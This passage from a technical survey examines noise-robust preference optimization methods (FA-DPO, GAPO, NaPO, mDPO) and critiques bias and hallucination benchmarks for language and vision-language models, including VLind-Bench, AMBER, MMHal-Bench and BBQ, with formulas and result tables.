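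A panel of reward models can cancel out its members' biases only if those biases differ in direction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 dedicated reward models on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence. Six favoured the male versions, four favoured the female ones, and six favoured neither, so a panel could cancel much of this bias. On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 favoured gender stereotypes and none leaned the other way, so a larger panel would only make the shared bias more consistent. Models trained with DPO and used as raters were close to neutral on gender stereotypes and may be better additions to a panel.

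A developer has to measure each rater's leaning on the topic before choosing the panel. A model's name and size are a poor guide to its leaning. ArmoRM-8B had no measurable gender preference on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Liu and Chu found that models from the same family tend to agree with one another, so several models from one company also make a weak panel.

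### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features of the pair

Relabelling costs money, so some methods try to learn where the errors are during training. FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues proposed, predicts each pair's flip probability from features $h(x)$ of the pair:

$$\epsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\epsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

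FA-DPO learns the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The features cover the lengths of the two responses, how probable they are under the model, and their gains over the reference model. For each of these, FA-DPO uses the average and the absolute difference between the two responses. Training alternates between updating the flip predictor and updating the language model.

With $p = \sigma(m)$, the weight of a pair is

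$$w = \frac{(1-2\epsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x}\,(1-p).$$

At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.50 for a flip probability of 0%, 0.40 for 10%, 0 for 50% and −0.10 for 60%. A negative weight trains the model towards the rejected response. In the running example, using the correct flip probabilities would lead the model to prefer the better response on both kinds of pair.

To test this, Xu and colleagues set up a similar predictor with random weights, adjusted it to flip a chosen share of the data, and flipped every pair to which it gave a flip probability above 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features. The table shows results in percent with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranked correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

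| Method | Accuracy, Pythia-1B on HH_Golden | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 65.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| cDPO | 60.9 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 34.6 |
| rDPO | 56.8 | 64.0 | 55.9 | 36.7 |
| ROPO | 62.0 | 66.6 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| FA-DPO | 98.8 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 59.0 |

The random-flip methods hardly improved on DPO, while FA-DPO lost little accuracy. The test suits FA-DPO well because it generated the flips with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits. It also flipped nearly every pair with certain features, while real raters make less regular errors.

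FA-DPO needs features that indicate which labels are wrong, and its standard features would miss some important errors. Those features don't change when the two responses are swapped. For example, a rater who always prefers the longer response errs only when the better one is shorter, and the absolute difference in length can't distinguish those pairs from the rest. The standard features also leave out the topic, so a developer would have to add a feature that identifies pairs concerning a stereotype.

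FA-DPO also needs a model that is mostly right to begin with. If 40% of labels favor the fair answer, the data fit a true preference of 0.40 with no flips as well as a true preference of 1 with 60% flips. The proof that the predictor converges assumes that the language model already gives the correct probabilities. In practice, FA-DPO first fits the predictor using what the model has learned early in training. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, that step raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. If the model starts with the stereotype, the predictor would have no evidence that the labels are wrong unless some trusted labels contradict the stereotype.

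### GAPO's test with length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, which requires neither features nor a flip rate. For each batch, GAPO temporarily shifts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then measures how far each pair's margin falls and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. The margin is the difference in average log-probability per token between a pair's two responses, computed without a reference model.

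Cho, Kim and Kim trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues after flipping labels either at random or based on length, so that shorter responses appeared better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Flip rate | DPO, length-dependent | Dr. DPO, length-dependent | GAPO, length-dependent | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
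| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |

With 20% of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO lost two points of accuracy. When the same share was flipped according to length, it lost 17 points and did slightly worse than guessing. This would be expected once the model has learned the wrong rule, because Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels the model disagrees with. GAPO did better at flip rates of 10 to 30%, but only matched DPO at 40%. DPO was less accurate at 10% than at 20%, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

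GAPO takes about twice as long per training step as a comparable method without the shift, and it only weakly separates wrong labels from right ones. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, and flipped pairs had 17% less weight on average than the others. If GAPO worked equally well on the example's stereotype pairs, the wrong labels would still have 55% of the total weight there. All its weights are positive, so it can't reverse a label.

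## Measuring whether bias has fallen

Most tests of robust losses and filters report win rates or ranking accuracy, which don't measure whether a model has become less biased. Bias benchmarks measure this more directly, but a model can score better on them without becoming less biased, for example by writing shorter descriptions of photographs, which contain fewer mistakes, or by answering every question with "unknown", which never repeats a stereotype.

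### VLind-Bench: four linked tests

VLind-Bench measures language bias with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model that reports a torch may be ignoring the picture. But it may also have failed to recognize the statue, or it may avoid contradicting common sense even when the text tells it to. To separate these causes, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, use four tests per item:

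| Test | Input | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | An ordinary picture of the statue | It holds a torch | It holds a sword |
| Visual perception | The picture with the sword | The Statue of Liberty is there | An umbrella is there |
| Commonsense bias | The sword picture and a sentence describing it | It holds a sword | It holds a torch |
| Language prior | The sword picture alone | It holds a sword | It holds a torch |

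A model passes a test only if it judges both statements correctly. The commonsense-bias score counts only items on which the model passed the knowledge test. The language-prior score counts only items on which it passed all three other tests:

$$S_{\text{LP}} = \frac{\text{items passed on all four tests}}{\text{items passed on the first three}}.$$

A higher score means less language bias. The table gives results from 2024 in percent. The last column is the share of all items on which the model passed the language-prior test, regardless of how it did on the other tests.

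| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior | Language prior, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 7B failed every item on the first two tests, so no items were left for the later ones. Guessing would pass a quarter of the items, but giving the same answer to both statements would pass none, so a score of 0 suggests that the model gave a fixed answer, not that it couldn't interpret the images. Vicuna 7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 7B, also scored 0 on the knowledge test, which included no images.

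Any training that breaks this habit will look like a large gain. After preference training with RLAIF-V, the same model passed 18% of items on knowledge and 8% on perception, and got a language-prior score of 25%. If its passes on the first three tests were independent, fewer than 1% of items reached the fourth, so the 25% is based on very few answers. Each model's score also covers a different set of items, so a model that improves on the early tests may reach harder items and score lower on the last test. Comparisons before and after training should therefore include the all-items column and the number of items used for each score.

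The benchmark has 302 contexts and 2,576 images. GPT-4 wrote 550 contexts, DALL-E 3 generated most of the images, and three graduate students voted on which to keep. For the knowledge and perception tests, people checked and repaired only the items that GPT-4o failed. Items may therefore still contain errors that GPT-4o also made, and the repairs favor GPT-4o over other models. Results also vary by subject. For example, GPT-4o's language-prior score was 61% on items about weight.

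Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, ran VLind-Bench on newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and added a measure that needs no labels. They ran each question with and without the image and compared the model's internal states layer by layer. In every model, when the question depended on the image, the internal states began to diverge clearly at a certain layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average distance after that layer had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on VLind-Bench, compared with 0.09 for the model's attention to the image. The measure requires access to the model's weights. A large distance shows that the image changed the computation, but the model may still have misinterpreted the image.

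### Counting invented objects: CHAIR, AMBER and Object HalBench

Other benchmarks ask for a description of an image and count the objects that aren't there. Their basic measure is CHAIR, from 2018, which *PruneHal* (2025) describes as the most widely used for this purpose. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{responses with an invented object}}{\text{all responses}}.$$

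Neither form shows why the model invented an object. Language bias is one cause, and poor eyesight is another.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a sofa, a lamp, a rug and a window. A long description mentions the first four and a cat, so one mention in five is wrong. "A dog on a sofa" has no errors, but it leaves out the lamp, rug and window. Length affects the response-level rate, the share of descriptions with at least one error, even if the model's accuracy per object stays the same. If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of descriptions with ten objects contain an error, compared with 19% of those with four. Training could therefore roughly halve the rate just by shortening descriptions from ten objects to four.

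AMBER adds a measure that exposes this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, had annotators list all visible objects in 1,004 images, along with objects that a model might wrongly expect there. For each response, they compute

$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{listed objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects listed for the image}}.$$

They also report Hal, the share of responses with at least one invented object, and Cog, the share of mentions that fall on the wrongly expected objects. Cog comes closest to language bias. The scores for these 2023 models, in percent, show why one number isn't enough:

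| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 |

GPT-4V does worse than Qwen-VL on Hal, but it covers far more of each image (Cover), and a smaller share of its mentions is wrong (CHAIR). The combined AMBER Score averages 1 − CHAIR with a score on yes/no questions. It leaves out coverage, so a model can raise its score by describing less. *PruneHal* reports CHAIR, Hal and Cog but not Cover, while *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports all four.

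AMBER extracts nouns automatically and keeps only those on its list of annotated objects, so it does not count an invented object that is not on the list for any image. Object HalBench has a similar limit because it covers only the object categories of COCO, a large collection of labeled photographs. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight prompts. ChatGPT then extracts the objects, and the benchmark reports error rates per response and per mention.

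Yu and colleagues also had people mark every kind of error, including wrong positions and numbers, in 146 responses from each of nine models. One of the models, LRV, reduces errors by limiting the length of its answers. On Object HalBench it had errors in 32% of responses, compared with 46% for LLaVA-1.5. But people found errors in 83% of its responses, the highest rate of the nine, and its answers were the least informative. Preference training lowered the Object HalBench rate of Yu and colleagues' own model from 51% to 12%, but lowered the rate of errors found by people only from 75% to 56%.

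CHAIR figures from AMBER and Object HalBench are not comparable, even for the same model. As *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, AMBER calculates a rate for each response and averages the rates, while Object HalBench calculates a single rate over the mentions in all responses. If one response has one error in two mentions and another has one error in ten, AMBER's method gives 30% and Object HalBench's gives 17%.

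In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) checked whether fewer errors come with less information. They tested six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. With LLaVA-NeXT, the share of responses with errors correlated with the share of real objects mentioned, at 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Two methods reduced errors on CHAIR without lowering the share of real objects mentioned, but none clearly improved both measures. If each correlation rests on only seven points (six methods and the unmodified model), either could be due to chance.

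Preference training doesn't always reduce coverage. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several datasets. Coverage, the share of real objects that the model mentioned, fell from 68% to 65% with the RLHF-V dataset but rose to 72% with POVID. A developer therefore has to measure coverage after each training run.

### MMHal-Bench and its judge

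MMHal-Bench replaces the object list with an LLM judge, which lets it cover counting, spatial relations and other errors. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 96 questions, 12 for each of eight types of error. The original judge, GPT-4, cannot see the image. It receives the question, the names of objects in the image, a human answer and the model's response. It then rates the response from 0 to 6 and decides whether the response contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the image doesn't support.

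The average rating and the hallucination rate don't always improve together. Reinforcement learning raised the average rating of Sun and colleagues' 7B model from 1.76 to 2.05, while its hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. The rating also rewards useful detail, so a higher average doesn't prove that a model invents less. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive responses can score well, and their instructions tell the judge not to count a failure to answer as a hallucination.

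GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases when judging two models, though the high rate of errors in both models makes this agreement less informative. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of one model's responses and 61% of the other's, so a judge that always answered "hallucination" would have matched GPT-4's verdicts about 73% of the time. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at this task because the written annotations leave out much of each image, so they used human judges instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* reports disagreement with about 20% of the ratings checked by hand. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) reports that fuller annotations raised GPT-4's accuracy on a similar test of about 250 sentences from 88% to 96%.

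Such errors can reverse a conclusion. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* also uses a version of the benchmark whose judge sees the image. After one training method, the model's rating fell from 2.95 to 2.80 with the original judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.99 with the judge that saw the image.

Scores from different years are not comparable either. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4 version that served as the original judge, so *SHIELD* (2025) had to rescore its baseline with a newer version. The questions also put LLaVA-13B at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues selected them to make it fail.

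### BBQ and the bias score

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests social bias with short stories about two people. In one example, a girl and a boy stay after math class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at math. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, only "unknown" is right. The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, or the reverse, so the text contains the answer. Each story also comes with the opposite question, who is good at math, to detect a model that names girls more often regardless of the question.

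In the ambiguous version, let $n$ be the number of questions, $k$ the number not answered "unknown", and $b$ the number of those answers that fit the stereotype. The bias score is

$$s = \frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{2b}{k} - 1\right) = \frac{b - (k-b)}{n}.$$

The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. For example, a model might give 200 answers other than "unknown" to 1,000 questions before training, 150 of them stereotyped and 50 anti-stereotyped. After training, it gives 50 such answers, 45 stereotyped and 5 anti-stereotyped. Its score falls from 0.10 to 0.04, although the stereotyped share of these answers rises from 75% to 90%.

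| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers other than "unknown" | 200 | 50 |
| Stereotyped | 150 | 45 |
| Anti-stereotyped | 50 | 5 |
| Bias score | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Stereotyped share of those answers | 75% | 90% |

The model makes fewer unfounded guesses, which is an improvement, but a larger share of them follow the stereotype. The score should therefore appear with the error rate and the stereotyped share. A score of 0 could also come from 100 stereotyped and 100 anti-stereotyped guesses, or from biases against different groups that cancel out.

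For disambiguated questions, the bias score is $2b/k - 1$, without the factor $k/n$. Half of the correct answers fit the stereotype, so a perfect model scores 0. Many researchers instead compare a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer fits the stereotype with its accuracy on questions where the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

The pattern in the worked example also occurs in real models. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1 on BBQ and averaged the results over five runs. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming that every wrong answer to an ambiguous question names one of the two people.

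| Model and prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias score, ambiguous | Stereotyped share of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard | 60% | 90% | 0.078 | 60% |
| 70B, standard | 92% | 87% | 0.041 | 75% |
| 70B, told to reconsider and avoid bias | 99% | 79% | 0.006 | 69% |

The larger model has about half the bias score of the smaller one, but its remaining errors are more stereotyped. Telling it to reconsider nearly eliminates the bias score on ambiguous questions but lowers accuracy by eight points on questions that the text answers. A developer who reported only the results on ambiguous questions would miss that drop. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, call it over-correction when a model answers "unknown" to a question it should answer.

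Liu and colleagues also found that question format changes the score. On ambiguous questions about social class, GPT-4o scored 0.05 with multiple choice and 0.22 with short written answers. On age, the scores were 0.31 and 0.44. Training on multiple-choice pairs could therefore lower the standard BBQ score while leaving more bias in free text. To score the free text, GPT-4o matched each response to one of the three options, and a manual check of more than 1,600 of these matches found two errors.

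BBQ's labels are more reliable than those of MMHal-Bench. Parrish and colleagues kept a template only if at least four of five people agreed with the intended answers. On 300 questions from the finished set, individual raters were right 95.7% of the time and the majority vote was right 99.7% of the time. BBQ's main limits are that it covers only stereotypes in the English-speaking United States and that its 58,492 questions are repetitive, since they come from only 325 templates. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

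### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are older tests that compare how probable a model finds different sentences. Besides its stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options, each StereoSet item has an irrelevant one. The stereotype score $ss$ is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, with 50 as the ideal. The language score $lms$ is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a relevant option to the irrelevant one. StereoSet combines them as

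$$\text{ICAT} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\, 100-ss)}{50}.$$

A model with $lms = 90$ and $ss = 60$ gets 72, and one that chooses at random gets 50. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they name. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is again 50.

Both tests contain seriously flawed items. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) found many pairs in which the sentences don't express a meaningful stereotype, differ in more than the group they mention, or compare groups that don't form a sensible contrast. Some of the supposed anti-stereotypes are just sentences without a stereotype. The CrowS-Pairs researchers have since acknowledged that these problems may make their dataset a poor indicator of bias.

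The 50% target is also a problem because a model can reach it by guessing, or come close if its biases cancel out, as the reward model Skywork-8B does. A change in the probabilities a model assigns may not change what it writes, so Parrish and colleagues scored BBQ on answers instead. Chen and colleagues replaced StereoSet's irrelevant option with "unknown", which gives the model a neutral answer but means the results can't be compared with the original scores. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are too unreliable to establish a finding on their own, but they can support one from BBQ.

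### Sample sizes and the models tested

Small benchmarks make small gains hard to detect. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a single rate near 50%.

| Benchmark | Independent units | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 questions | ±10 points |
| Object HalBench | 300 images | ±6 |
| VLind-Bench | 302 contexts | ±6 |
| BBQ | 325 templates | up to ±5 |
| AMBER | 1,004 images | ±3 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 pairs | ±3 |
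| StereoSet, sentence test | 2,123 items | ±2 |

The figure for BBQ assumes the worst case, in which all questions from one template get the same result. Subsets have wider margins. CrowS-Pairs has only 60 pairs about disability, which gives a margin of ±13 points, and MMHal-Bench has 12 questions of each type.

Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, because only the questions where their results differ matter. Suppose training removes hallucinations from 15 responses on MMHal-Bench and introduces them in 7 others. The hallucination rate falls by eight percentage points, but if each of those 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 13% of the time.

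Research on these benchmarks also lags behind the models people use. Fazli and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP in September 2026, and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, all from 2023. Chen and colleagues' BBQ results from 2026 are for models released in 2024. A method that removes the errors of a 2023 model may have little left to correct in a current one. Where newer models are tested, progress can look slow. *SHIELD* tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. On POPE's hardest COCO questions, accuracy was 85.3% for Qwen2-VL, 85.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 86.2% for Qwen3-VL. Wrong or unclear labels could cause such a plateau, as could errors that the three generations share.

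### Crediting a gain to noise handling

A lower bias score after training doesn't show that better handling of wrong labels caused it. Six controls rule out the main alternatives:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO on the same pairs | Any preference training would have helped |
| Equal numbers of pairs and training steps | The model trained for longer or shorter |
| Flips added at known rates | The gain has nothing to do with wrong labels |
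| Several runs with different random seeds | One run was lucky |
| A second benchmark of a different kind | The model learned the format of the first |
| Tests of general ability and of needless refusals | The model says less or knows less |

Dataset size can change which dataset looks best. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, training on all 17,000 POVID pairs gave an MMHal-Bench rating of 3.16, about the same as the 3.15 from 5,700 RLHF-V pairs. With 5,000 pairs each, POVID fell to 2.93, slightly below the model's 2.95 before preference training, while RLHF-V reached 3.25. A fair test of a filter compares the filtered data with a random subset of the same size, trained for the same number of steps.

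Added flips show whether the advantage grows with the noise. Let $B(\epsilon)$ be a bias score, such as the hallucination rate, after training with a share $\epsilon$ of labels flipped. The advantage over DPO is

$$G(\epsilon) = B_{\text{DPO}}(\epsilon) - B_{\text{new}}(\epsilon).$$

If the bias rate on the original labels is 30% with DPO and 27% with the new method, then $G(0)$ is 3 points. If the rates are 42% and 31% after 30% of labels are flipped, then $G(0.3)$ is 11 points, so the gap grew by 8 points with the added noise. The original 3-point gap could come from errors already in the data or from something unrelated to label noise. The flips should include systematic ones, because a loss can handle random flips and still fail on systematic ones, as Dr. DPO did.

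A method's advantage can grow with the number of wrong labels even if the method can't identify them. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew as Luo and colleagues flipped more labels, although PLC-DPO found the flipped pairs no better than chance. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the method's weights among the pairs and training again. If the shuffled weights work equally well, the gain comes from weaker or faster training rather than from identifying errors.

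The second benchmark should differ in format from both the first and the training pairs. BBQ with written answers can accompany the multiple-choice version, and AMBER can accompany VLind-Bench. For general ability, Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, which contains questions that a model can't answer without the image. No method they tested raised the average score for more than one of the three models. With LLaVA-1.5, one method gained six points in mathematics but lost ten in science and technology. Measuring needless refusals requires counting how often the model replies "unknown" to questions that have an answer, such as those in BBQ's disambiguated half.

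Different fields omit different controls. Papers on robust losses usually include plain DPO and added label flips, but most measure general quality instead of bias, and many rely on a single training run. Papers on vision-language models measure hallucination, but Fazli and colleagues found that they rarely check how informative the answers are or whether other abilities suffer. Studies also often don't keep data volume equal across methods. The earlier study that ranked POVID first on MMHal-Bench didn't, and neither does PrefCleanBench.

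## Reducing modality bias in vision-language models

Robust losses are useful for reducing modality bias because developers can easily generate biased responses but mislabel many of them in the process. NaPO (noise-aware preference optimization), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, combines such data with a loss that adapts to the noise. Other methods start from the view that DPO can teach a model to neglect the image even when every label is right.

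### How NaPO makes biased responses

NaPO starts from RLAIF-V, a public dataset of preference pairs about images, labelled by AI models. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues generate a language-biased response by hiding the image and a vision-biased response by hiding the question. Without the question, the model describes what it sees regardless of what the user asked. Each new response becomes the rejected response in a pair with RLAIF-V's chosen response. They call the enlarged dataset RLAIF-V-Bias.

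Some language-biased responses are correct by luck, as with the brown bear. A model that never saw the question may also write a good response, for example by describing the picture when the user only asked for a description. Both kinds of label error are systematic, which limits how much a robust loss can help.

### Setting q from the data

NaPO uses the family of losses between log loss and absolute error. A parameter $q$ sets how strongly the loss discounts pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking, and NaPO calculates it from the average margin in each batch. A small average margin suggests that many rejected responses are about as good as the chosen ones, so $q$ rises and the loss moves towards absolute error. A large average margin lowers $q$ and moves the loss back towards DPO. For example, a pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.58 when $q = 0.2$ and 0.16 when $q =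 0.8$.

NaPO calculates $q$ from the average log-probability per token for language-biased responses and from the sum over all tokens for vision-biased ones. The choice between average and sum can reverse the sign of a margin. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 20 tokens with an average of −1. The chosen response leads by 0.5 on the average but trails by 30 on the sum, because longer responses accumulate more negative terms.

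Zhang and colleagues based this rule on only 100 hand-labelled samples. The rule depends on response length, so a dataset with longer or shorter responses might need a different one.

The adaptive $q$ has two limits. It applies to a whole batch, so it doesn't separate mislabeled pairs from correct ones. Margins tend to grow during training even on wrong labels, so $q$ can fall just as the model starts to memorize those labels.

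NaPO then adds up three losses, one each for the original, language-biased and vision-biased pairs, with weights that change during training.

### What the data and the loss each contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested NaPO on VLind-Bench with two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5, a model from 2023. Higher scores mean less bias.

| Model | Training | Commonsense bias | Language prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | DPO on RLAIF-V | 39.4 | 25.4 |
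| 7B | DPO on RLAIF-V-Bias | 43.4 | 32.2 |
| 7B | NaPO on RLAIF-V-Bias | 58.9 | 44.0 |
| 13B | DPO on RLAIF-V | 37.1 | 21.2 |
| 13B | NaPO on RLAIF-V-Bias | 42.1 | 25.1 |

For the 7B model, NaPO raised the commonsense bias and language prior scores by about 19 points each. The new data account for 4 points of the gain on commonsense bias and 7 on language prior, and the change from DPO to NaPO accounts for the other 15 and 12. The gain from changing to NaPO measures the effect of the robust loss only if the DPO run kept NaPO's changing weights on the three types of pair. If it didn't, some of that gain comes from balancing the data rather than from handling wrong labels.

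Another ablation does not fit the noise explanation well. With only the language-biased pairs added, NaPO scored 40.4 on commonsense bias, below DPO's 44.7. These are the pairs where lucky guesses are expected to be a problem, so a loss that handles noise well should have helped. The paper also reports the same language-prior score as 31.4 in one table and 41.4 in another, a discrepancy almost as large as the gain from changing the loss.

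The gains at 13B are much smaller, at 5 and 4 points, and are hard to compare with other work. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured a language-prior score of 42.0 for LLaVA-1.5 13B before any preference training, well above the 25.1 it reached with NaPO. Either preference training made the model worse, or the two groups calculated the score differently. Zhang and colleagues' figures are closer to the 20.9% that Lee and colleagues found when they counted all items.

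The 7B baseline score may also be based on very few answers, as was Lee and colleagues' score for a 7B model trained on RLAIF-V. If NaPO changed how many items reached the last test, the scores before and after training were calculated on different sets of questions.

Zhang and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations, but RLAIF-V already reduces them without the added pairs. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, list results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B before and after RLAIF-V training. The model's hallucination rate fell from 59% to 32% on MMHal-Bench and from 39% to 16% on AMBER, with almost no change in coverage.

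*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examined four preference-trained models, including RLAIF-V, on the yes/no questions in POPE. Preference training had made the models answer yes less often. When the researchers shifted the untrained model's threshold until it answered yes equally often, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of each trained model's, and it gave the same answer as the trained model to at least 94% of the questions. Most of the change on POPE therefore came from answering yes less often rather than from better use of the image. In descriptions, RLAIF-V kept more of its gain than two of the other models after the researchers controlled for how early each response stopped.

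### Why correct labels would not be enough

NaPO treats wrong labels as the obstacle. But DPO has no term that requires the model to use the image. Let $v$ be the image and $x$ the question. The log-probability of a response splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v, x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid v, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The first part is how probable the response is from the text alone. The second is the image's contribution, meaning how much more probable the response becomes when the model sees the image. Let $B$ be the amount by which training raises the first part, and $V$ the amount by which it raises the second. The DPO margin is then

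$$m = \beta\,\big[(B_w - B_l) + (V_w - V_l)\big],$$

where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on the sum. If chosen responses differ from rejected ones in tone, length or plausibility, the model can widen the margin through $B$ and leave $V$ at zero. Correct labels don't prevent this, because a correctly labelled pair can still differ in tone or length.

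In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset, once with the images and once without. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. Both runs used the same labels, so including the images brought no measurable improvement on this benchmark.

In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem after training. When they added heavy noise to 100 images, a preference-trained model's performance fell by only 9%.

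Chen and Li trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the RLHF-V pairs and measured how much the probability of the chosen responses rose with and without the image. The gain was larger without the image, so $V_w$ was negative even though humans had labeled the pairs carefully. For example, if the log-probability of a response rises by 5 with the image and by 8 without it, the image's contribution has fallen by 3, although the response has become more probable.

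A model that learns to write better answers will assign them higher probability with or without an image, so a rising text-only probability isn't always a fault. Chen and Li also found a healthier pattern in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the gain with the image stayed further above the text-only gain.

### Comparing images instead of responses

mDPO adds a second type of pair, in which the response stays the same and the image changes. The model sees the chosen response once with the original image $v$ and once with a damaged copy $v'$, and learns to find it more probable with the original:

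$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v', x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v', x)}\right).$$

The text-only part is identical in both terms and cancels, so improving the wording alone can't lower this loss. mDPO adds this loss and an anchor, $-\log\sigma(\beta\,g(y_w))$, to the DPO loss, where $g(y_w)$ is the gain of the chosen response. The anchor discourages the model from lowering the chosen response's probability, which DPO allows as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

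With Bunny, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 56% after DPO and 42% after mDPO. Removing the image loss raised mDPO's rate to 53%, and removing the anchor raised it to 48%. About half of the improvement in the average rating came from 12 questions that contain a false premise about the image, where the rating rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Those questions test language bias well, because a model that relies on the text will answer as if the premise were true. On AMBER, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 59% to 38%, but the model also described less of the image, with coverage falling from 74% to 67%.

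The damaged image has to be similar enough to the original to be a useful comparison, because a model can reject an unrelated image without looking at the details that the answer mentions. Wang and colleagues got the best results with a random crop of less than 20% of the image. With this crop, 27% of responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 41% with an unrelated image and 44% with plain DPO.

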